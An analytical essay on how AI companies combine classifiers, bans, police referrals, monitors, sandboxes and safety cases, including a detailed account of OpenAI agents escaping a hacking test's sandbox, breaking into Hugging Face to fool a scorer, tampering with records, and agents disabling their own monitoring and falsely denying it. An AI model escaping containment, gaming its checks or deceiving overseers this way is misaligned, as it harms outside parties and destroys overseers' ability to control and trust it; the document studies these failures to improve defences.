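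OpenAI employees discussed whether to report the user, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal, so the decision does not seem to have been careless. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Canadian police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

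OpenAI has not always worded the threshold the same way. The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". A believable plan for next year would meet that wording, but would not if "or" were replaced with "and". Both versions require a plan, but someone can write about violence for weeks without mentioning a target or a date.

A second failure came after the ban, when OpenAI's system for finding banned users who come back missed another account that the attacker had used. Staff discovered that account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary's letter gives no details of what the attacker did with it.

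A ban is also a weak response to this kind of danger. It can seriously disrupt hackers who need the model to do their work, but a person can commit a shooting without ChatGPT. Once the company bans the account, it can no longer see whether the person's messages are getting worse. So when reviewers are worried enough to ban someone for violent content, whether they tell the police matters much more than the ban.

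That decision is hard because so few of the people who write about violence will ever commit it. Suppose that reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and that 10 of those users will go on to attack someone. These invented numbers show what might happen under three rules:

| Whom the company refers to the police | People referred | Future attackers among them | Other people referred per attacker |
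|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a credible and imminent plan | 50 | 2 | 24 |
| Users who seem dangerous, even without a stated plan | 1,000 | 7 | 142 |
| Everyone with violent content | 10,000 | 10 | 999 |

The strict rule misses eight of the ten attackers. The loosest rule misses none, but the police would have to investigate about a thousand harmless people, such as novelists and angry teenagers, for every real attacker. The police would probably start to ignore the reports. The middle rule looks best here, but only because the example assumes that reviewers can tell fairly well who is dangerous.

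### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI has moved towards something like the middle rule. O'Leary wrote that the company no longer waited for users to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before referring them to the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have told the police about the account it banned in June 2025.

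O'Leary dated this work to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had probably begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention any review of older bans under the new criteria. Such a review might have led to a referral in time, although nobody can know whether the police would then have prevented the attack. A review would be sensible for any company that lowers such a threshold, since it already has a list of the people the old threshold excluded.

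The letter also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the automated systems' thresholds. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact who could be notified when they might need support, which would give the company an alternative to calling the police about a worrying user.

A larger update followed on 30 October. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat when someone kept fixating on violence. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such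 chats.

Most of these measures are too new for anyone to have assessed their effect. OpenAI says its referrals are already helping to disrupt violent plots, and it cites news reports of two cases. In one, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil.

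The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and orders to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man was jailed. The complaint is reasonable either way, because it is hard to tell how serious someone was from half of a conversation.

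### What enforcement figures leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September 2026. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that is roughly one referral per million users at most. The figure shows that OpenAI now refers people regularly, but not whether it refers the right ones. As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not disclose the number for any earlier quarter, the countries involved or how many referrals led to an arrest. Even an arrest wouldn't prove that OpenAI had referred the right person, as the Brazilian case shows.

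Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but this count doesn't show how many such accounts it missed. These were only some of its bans in that period, but suppose for simplicity that they were all of them. Anthropic would have missed about 92 accounts if it had caught 90% of those used for hacking, and about 7,500 if it had caught 10%.

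Outsiders could also learn little from a rise in bans, because it could mean that misuse had increased, that monitoring had improved or that the company had started to enforce its rules more strictly. To tell these apart, they would need an estimate of the misuse that nobody caught. The Swedish breast-screening trial could use its follow-up figures to estimate the cancers that screening had missed, but AI companies have no comparable figures for misuse.

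Anthropic picked the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them to study the attackers' techniques. People who used Claude a lot and for more complicated work probably left more detail. This may partly explain one of the main conclusions, that attackers are using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations.

The threat reports are even more selective. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. CyberScoop concluded from the report that AI has removed the skill advantage state-backed hackers had over lone criminals. One case involved Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. Such a case can show that students can now do this work, but not how many are doing it.

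Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may have kept attackers away, but the report can't rule out that attackers had less access to those models or hid their activity better.

A company can only report the misuse it has found, so every case in a threat report ends with the company stopping somebody. Tumbler Ridge is informative partly because people learned about it from the attack itself. They then discovered a decision that OpenAI would now make differently and an account that its software had missed. If outsiders could trace more serious crimes back to chatbot conversations, they might find more failures like these.

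Threat reports also leave out some of the safeguards' successes, such as people who ask for help with a crime and give up when refused, or who never try because they expect a ban. The published cases may therefore understate how well safeguards stop amateurs and overstate how well they stop skilled attackers who avoid detection.

Companies choose which enforcement cases and figures to publish, and they have reasons to make their work look good. Even so, Anthropic announced that spies had used its product to steal from other technology companies, which must have been uncomfortable. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the number of bans or the number of referrals by country, so the reports could be as hard to interpret as the current figures.

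Given these gaps, the evidence shows only that monitoring and human investigators catch some of the misuse that refusal training lets through, even when the attackers work for a government. They have often caught it after the harm began. Nobody outside the companies can say what share they catch, or how many banned users continue with another model.

### Holding back models whose safeguards are too weak

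People can also respond to a weakness in a safeguard before an attacker uses it to do serious harm. This happened twice with Anthropic's models in 2026, once on the government's orders and once by the company's choice.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail, but Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak for Fable 5.

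Before the launch, several teams, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The new technique may not have been universal either. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. But Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known more than it put in the letter.

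Both models were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company repaired a known fault quickly, in less than three weeks, but the 99% figure covers only the technique that had caused the trouble.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

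Some news coverage confused the release pause with Anthropic's separate decision, in the same essay, to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The release pause is supposed to last until the classifiers are good enough. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay.

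The release pause required a judgement that classifiers can't make. Anthropic's leaders had to weigh the classifiers' results against the harm a new model could do, and they had the authority to delay a valuable product.

It is also an admission that the existing classifiers would not have been adequate for more capable models. Outsiders can't tell how far short they fell, because the passage gives neither the standard nor the classifiers' miss rate. Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide when its classifiers have met it. The company had just sold shares to the public, so the pressure to resume releases could become considerable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news, so there was little sign of this pressure at first, but a share price can rise for many reasons.

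A pause before launch is much less disruptive than a sudden shutdown, because nobody depends on the model yet. But it doesn't change models already on sale, and attackers can still use those or another company's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that responsible practices will spread as rivals compete for staff and customers who care about them. Amodei also wants legislation, which would matter more if competition rewarded the companies that released their models first.

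## Do the combined measures hold when AI agents act on their own?

Developers use classifiers and account bans mainly to stop people with bad intentions. But in July 2026, without anyone asking them to, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and some looked for ways to cheat.

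Agents are harder to oversee than chatbots partly because they work quickly and in large numbers. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures, OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematics problem. Nobody can approve each step at that scale. Some steps are also irreversible, such as posting private data online, though a company can restore a deleted folder from a backup.

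Rare behaviour also becomes likely when many agents are running. If each agent has an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, and a company runs 30,000 agents, there is about a 95% chance that at least one gets out. If the agents can communicate, one agent's discovery soon helps all of them, much as a published jailbreak helps people who couldn't have found it themselves.

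An agent may also test its limits without encouragement from an attacker. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to complete one. Researchers call this reward hacking. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. As the run went on, the model increasingly probed parts of its environment that it should have left alone. This sometimes earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

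### The layers around an agent

Training should teach an agent to keep to its task, and to stop if it can't continue without breaking the rules. Restricted permissions limit which files, tools and accounts the agent can use, and a sandbox limits which computers it can reach. Each of these measures can prevent harm by itself.

The remaining layers deal with an agent that has already gone wrong. A monitor has to detect the problem, an alert has to reach someone, that person has to recognise the danger, and there has to be a reliable way to stop the work. The response fails if any step fails, so if each independently succeeded nine times in ten, the whole response would succeed only about two-thirds of the time. The response also has to finish before the agent does serious damage.

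OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. 日本時事新聞 summarises which protections matter most at each:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, for ordinary work | Training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | Training, classifiers and later investigation |

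OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it can't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Isolation is less practical once people need the agent for real work. An employee's agent may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI considers the move from research to employee use a major change in risk. Customers can approve some of an agent's actions themselves, but they often miss dangerous ones.

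### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents worked in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent, so its agents rarely gave up. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

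METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

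The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account and an application on two other companies' services. OpenAI reports that none of its own customers' data was affected.

The attack didn't even help the agents cheat. Many already had the answers to their tasks but believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI's scorer didn't include.

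Training did not prevent the attack, though it had some effect. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, a few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. But of the 533 agents using the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Most of the attack came from copies of the same research model, so an argument that persuaded one agent was likely to persuade others. Copies of a model are therefore poor checks on each other, as are monitors with similar training.

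Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were involved.

### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI switches off its classifiers for tests like ExploitGym because it wants to know how dangerous a model could be without them. Several other protections that customers' agents normally have were also missing. OpenAI later tried some of them on records of the incident or on new runs of the test:

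| Safeguard | During the incident | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous hacking | Off | Would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers |
| Instructions and software that guide agents in products | Replaced with simpler versions | Can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure |
| Auto-review of risky actions | Off | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
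| Monitor that reads the chain of thought | Not running on this test | Would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Sandbox | On | Agents got past it through previously unknown software flaws |

So the incident was mostly a failure of one layer, the sandbox, which had few other safeguards to back it up. Unlike a classifier that blocked the agents, a monitor that only raised alerts wouldn't have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but it hadn't extended them to these tests.

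OpenAI's later findings are encouraging, but they come from the company's own experiments, some of which it calls preliminary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise the same behaviour. The company then reported that the monitors were very effective on activity related to the incident. That is a useful test of the fix, but weaker evidence that the monitors would catch something new.

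Even a hundredfold reduction, from 700 attackers to seven, might not have prevented damage, because one agent found the first working credentials and then shared them with the rest.

### Why OpenAI didn't notice sooner

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled a later incident did not understand the significance |
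| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a shared software service | Investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 17 July | Were still active on OpenAI's own systems | Asked Hugging Face whether its security incident had affected OpenAI's data |
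| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert, linked the agents to the attack and disclosed it |

The missing monitor explains part of the delay, but software did raise alerts in June and early July. People investigated both times but didn't see how serious the problem was. In early July, they treated it as an ordinary security incident and fixed the flaws they had found. Within two days after the tests restarted, agents had found another way onto the internet.

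The problem also did not clearly belong to any one team. A security specialist might see a compromised server and repair it, while an alignment researcher might ask why the agents compromised it and whether they would try again. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. This makes the claim about the chain-of-thought monitor less reassuring. An extra day's warning would have helped only if someone had used it to stop the test, and staff had already let the test continue after one alert.

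The alert that finally exposed the attack was partly luck, because it came from the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. Without the alert, the investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI before OpenAI discovered it.

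OpenAI took even longer to stop everything. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. A company can't quickly stop its models without a complete list of where they are running.

### Other incidents with agents

Anthropic, like OpenAI, tested hacking agents without its usual safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that left out the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, suggested at a briefing that missing safeguards and too little red teaming may have contributed to some of the recent incidents.

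In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the authorities learned of the breach only in September, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. The harm was probably much smaller than at Hugging Face, but the warning took about three months, compared with about a week for Hugging Face.

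In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). These cases differ from the Hugging Face incident, in which the best monitor was not running. A monitor adds much less protection if the agent it watches has permission to change it, because one overstep can then defeat both layers. Restricting those permissions protects the monitor even when the agent misunderstands its instructions.

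### An escape in September

OpenAI's new arrangements had an unplanned test on 20 September. An agent working on a research question in a restricted training environment found a gap in the environment's network controls and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help.

Detection was much faster this time. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. After the agents regained internet access in July, OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice anything suspicious.

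But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under a rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert. The company's public account doesn't explain why stopping the agent took so long. The agent seems to have done little harm, but a more dangerous one could have done a lot in that time. On 11 July, agents were sharing working credentials with other agents only 26 minutes after first reaching confidential data on Hugging Face's servers.

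### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI first responded to the July incident by pausing the reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for the slowdown, which was early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

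OpenAI then rebuilt the research environment so that frontier models train offline. Besides the sandbox, a virtual machine separates each agent's work from the computer it runs on, and network controls cut the cluster off from the internet. After the September escape, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers to close that route. An agent should now have to defeat several barriers to get out, but these could still fail together, for instance if an agent gained control of the system that manages them all.

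OpenAI is also changing how agents respond when they get stuck, by expanding its use of graders that reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training teaches agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents. The training addresses two causes of the July attack, but no published results yet show how well it works on a very persistent model.

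Like the chatbot classifiers, the new monitoring system runs a check that needs little compute before one that needs more. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which review the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. More powerful investigators take over as a case becomes more worrying.

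OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic's latest chatbot classifiers probably add about 1%. The two systems aren't directly comparable, but an agent's long series of actions is much harder to judge than a single answer. In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement covered any work with tools.

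OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the agent has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

This second rule may be the most important change to human oversight. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they let it continue because they didn't see a reason to stop it. The rule will sometimes interrupt expensive training unnecessarily, so responders may feel pressure to call an alert false before they are sure. OpenAI's plan therefore also specifies who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and the company hopes eventually to shut down runs automatically in severe cases.

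In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system stops a model 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. It halts the model's output in the infrastructure that runs it, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. According to 日本時事新聞, stored permission checks cause the delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

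If Control Room itself breaks down, the models stop too, which engineers call a fail-safe design. This would have helped in September, when the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running.

But the 35 seconds don't include the time to notice a problem and decide what to do. If the monitor took 15 minutes, as in September, and staff used their full 30 minutes, the whole response would take about 46 minutes. Control Room would account for just over 1% of that. OpenAI can avoid the human delay in the clearest cases. For example, its monitoring now stops work automatically when it detects that a research model has reached the internet. In less obvious cases, detecting and judging the problem faster would help much more than stopping the work faster.

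### Which repairs outsiders have tested

Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from OpenAI. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. These red-teaming agents reported weaknesses in the virtual machines, the internet restrictions and the separation between tasks. This suggests that the exercise was serious, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

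METR's investigation gives independent evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether the fixes work. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the planned fixes. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, but METR found no removals important to its conclusions beyond those the report notes.

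OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its main findings and suggest improvements. This advice is useful, but it doesn't replace an independent attempt to break the repaired system. OpenAI has not published an outside test of the offline environment, the 30-minute target or the 35-second stopping time.

Outside researchers have studied monitoring more, and the results are mixed. They have found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in December 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor.

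The monitors also need accurate records of what an agent did and thought. METR found small-scale tampering with recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. Both found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents also discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, which made the investigation much easier. Monitors that depend on this will miss more if future models write down less of their reasoning.

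OpenAI now evaluates how easy each model is to monitor, both during training and before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives guidelines for the safety documentation the company wants before a frontier training run continues.

### Internal tests and customer use

Most of this evidence comes from research and testing inside AI companies, where conditions differ from customer use. The Hugging Face agents had hacking tasks that some of them could not complete, far more time to reason than OpenAI's products allow, and few of the usual safeguards. A customer's coding agent has classifiers, product instructions and often auto-review. The July incident therefore shows what capable agents can do when a sandbox is nearly the only barrier, but it is much weaker evidence that the full set of measures fails.

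It also can't show that the full combination works, because OpenAI ran the missing safeguards on recorded or repeated tests, where nothing depended on the result. That is a concern, since the agents in the October cases weakened monitoring that was actually in place. Chan's criticism also applies. Published results may be a poor guide to how a model will behave if the company tests it in one setting and uses it in another.

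Customer use adds dangers that the internal tests left out, because customers give agents a much wider range of tasks and some customers want the agent to do harm. After release, OpenAI relies more on investigators who look for misuse and misbehaviour across many accounts, usually after the agent has acted.

A low rate of serious misbehaviour in testing doesn't guarantee a small number of incidents in use, because customers may run far more tasks than testers do. If the extra safeguards made such misbehaviour 100 times rarer for each task, but customers ran 1,000 times as many tasks as the company's testers, there would still be ten times as many incidents. The true number may be far lower, since ordinary customers rarely ask for anything like ExploitGym.

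## How could anyone show that the combination works?

A developer might report, to use invented figures, that its classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, that red teamers took 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and that its reviewers judge 80% of flagged cases correctly. Even if all three figures were accurate, nobody could calculate from them how often a harmful request gets past the whole system. The figures use different units and come from different cases. The developer picked the classifier's test questions, the red teamers picked their own attacks, and the reviewers saw only what the classifier had flagged. If every score used the same unit, the overall rate would still depend on how often the different checks miss the same requests.

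A score also leaves out whatever the safeguard never sees. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test, from 21 July to 11 August, of the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The researchers estimated that the system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or anything stronger, according to *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026). If the monitor caught 95% of the dangerous actions it saw, and such actions were equally common in the rest of the traffic, it would catch between 71% and 89% of the total. The researchers also found several ways that agents could in principle have avoided the monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this.

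### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to connect such results to a decision. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts, requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The same model would therefore need one safety case for answering the public's questions and another for running inside a company's network.

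There are two main ways to argue that a model is safe. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model couldn't cause harm even if someone wanted it to. In a control safety case, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm but argues that the safeguards will prevent it. Only a control safety case needs evidence that the safeguards work together.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for gathering that evidence on misuse:

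1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders gather some of it or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

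UK AISI also encourages developers to show the justification to outsiders and publish at least a redacted version. The five steps don't include a minimum standard, so a developer could follow them all and still choose one that is too low, but readers would be able to see which standard it chose.

### A worked example for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to an imaginary developer whose model could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the model adds less expected harm per year than some threshold.

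The threat is someone working alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The model's safeguards are refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, bans, a bounty for reporting jailbreaks, and daily patches.

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and a grader compares each answer with what the model would say without safeguards. A curve for each red teamer shows how many requests they have fulfilled over time. The developer pays red teamers by results and makes sure none of them owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

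If the developer kept banning the red teamers, they would have less time to look for jailbreaks. So in this test, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account instead of banning them, and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to find out how long the penalty should be. Experts adjust the penalty for illegal methods the team can't try, such as buying stolen identities.

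The timing of patches needs a similar adjustment. A red teamer who found a universal jailbreak could use it on every request in one afternoon, before the daily patch. But a real attacker also has to do the physical work, and in this example can't use more than about three answers a day. So the developer patches the test system after every three successful answers, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

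The developer now has an estimate of how much time the safeguards cost an attacker, and uses what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model to turn it into an estimate of harm. If *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a success, *f(t)* the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*, then:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

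Safeguards change *p(t)* by making everything take longer. Suppose an attacker needs *r* answers, can use *Q* of them a day, and spends an extra *E(r)* days getting past the safeguards. Then:

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

The attacker ends up with the same chance of success, but *E(r)* days later. By then many attackers will have given up.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 20 people a year make an attempt, and each needs 60 answers, which takes 20 days at three a day. Anyone who gets all 60 has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. The red teamers took 50 days to get past the safeguards for all 60 requests and would have lost 15 accounts on the way. If each account takes two days to replace, bans add 30 days, so an attacker needs 100 days altogether (20 + 50 + 30).

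| | Days needed | Attackers who keep trying that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model not released | 200 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Model with safeguards | 100 | 5% | 0.1 |

The model with safeguards adds 0.08 successful attacks per year (0.1 − 0.02), compared with 1.18 without them. A developer with a threshold of 0.2 could release the model.

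### When the developer has to respond

The estimate can become wrong the day after release, because far more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. In the example, the red team therefore keeps working as long as the model is available, and it can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the black market, as a criminal would. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

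Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, but they simulated whether it would be soon enough. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, but the risk doesn't reach the threshold until three months later because attackers still need time to do the rest of the work. A developer who reacted within a month would have time to spare. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 would have met this deadline.

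### The assumptions that matter most

The biggest weakness is probably the estimate of how long attackers will keep trying. The developer can measure how long red teamers need, but has to ask experts what share of would-be attackers would persist for 100 days. If that share were 20% instead of the 5% in my example, the model would add 0.38 successful attacks a year and fail the test, even with the same safeguards.

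The case also covers only novices. It assumes that the model can't add much risk in any other way, which the developer would need to show separately. A safety case like this would not have covered the espionage groups that used Claude, because they were neither alone nor short of money.

Speed matters just as much. A month's delay may be acceptable if an attack takes several months of laboratory work, but in one of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed only a few hours to copy and sort a victim's database. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't suit harms that happen this quickly or need only a few requests.

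The developer must also keep the safeguards running and notice when they stop. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it hadn't noticed earlier. A promise to respond within a month does little good if the developer doesn't know about the failure. The same problem arises if an attacker finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it private.

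Another assumption is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues thought models weren't capable enough to reliably fake good behaviour in safety tests. That is harder to assume now that models often recognise tests.

Finally, the model measures how much harm one product adds to what would have happened anyway. If a competitor's poorly protected AI model already gives attackers the same help, releasing another adds little harm. Every company could then pass its own test while the total risk remained high.

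Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can choose each value cautiously, so that the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. But a developer who is too cautious about every value will keep raising false alarms. I think the model is useful mainly because it shows which numbers the decision depends on. An outsider who disagreed with the 5% could replace it and see whether the conclusion changed.

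### Tests of the whole chain

A developer could avoid some of these assumptions by measuring the layers together. One way is to switch off one layer at a time and see how many more attacks succeed. This works well for layers that catch different cases, but can badly mislead when they overlap. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of attacks alone and 91% together. Switching off either one lets through only an additional 1% of all attacks, so each looks almost worthless, even though switching off both lets every attack through.

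To avoid this mistake, the developer would also have to test combinations of layers. Five layers have 32 possible combinations (2⁵), which is manageable for automated attacks but not for human red teamers, who may need thousands of hours for each.

Airport security uses a different kind of test, called threat image projection. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener doesn't know whether the weapon is real until they respond. The airport learns how often screeners miss a weapon during ordinary work, and the screeners practice spotting something they almost never see.

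An AI company could do the same by planting harmful conversations in its real traffic. Tests that start at the first filter would measure the whole chain, including whether a case reaches a reviewer and what the reviewer decides. A few staff outside the review team would need to know which cases were fake so that nobody reported them to the police. The company would also have to keep any dangerous answers from leaking.

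Suppose the company plants 100 such cases, the software passes 90 to reviewers and the reviewers confirm 72. The whole chain would then catch about 72% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 80%. The reviewers would have missed 18 cases and the software 10. But this figure would apply only to attacks like the planted ones, and a clever attacker would try something else. Red teamers could make the test harder by designing new cases, as long as the reviewers didn't know about them.

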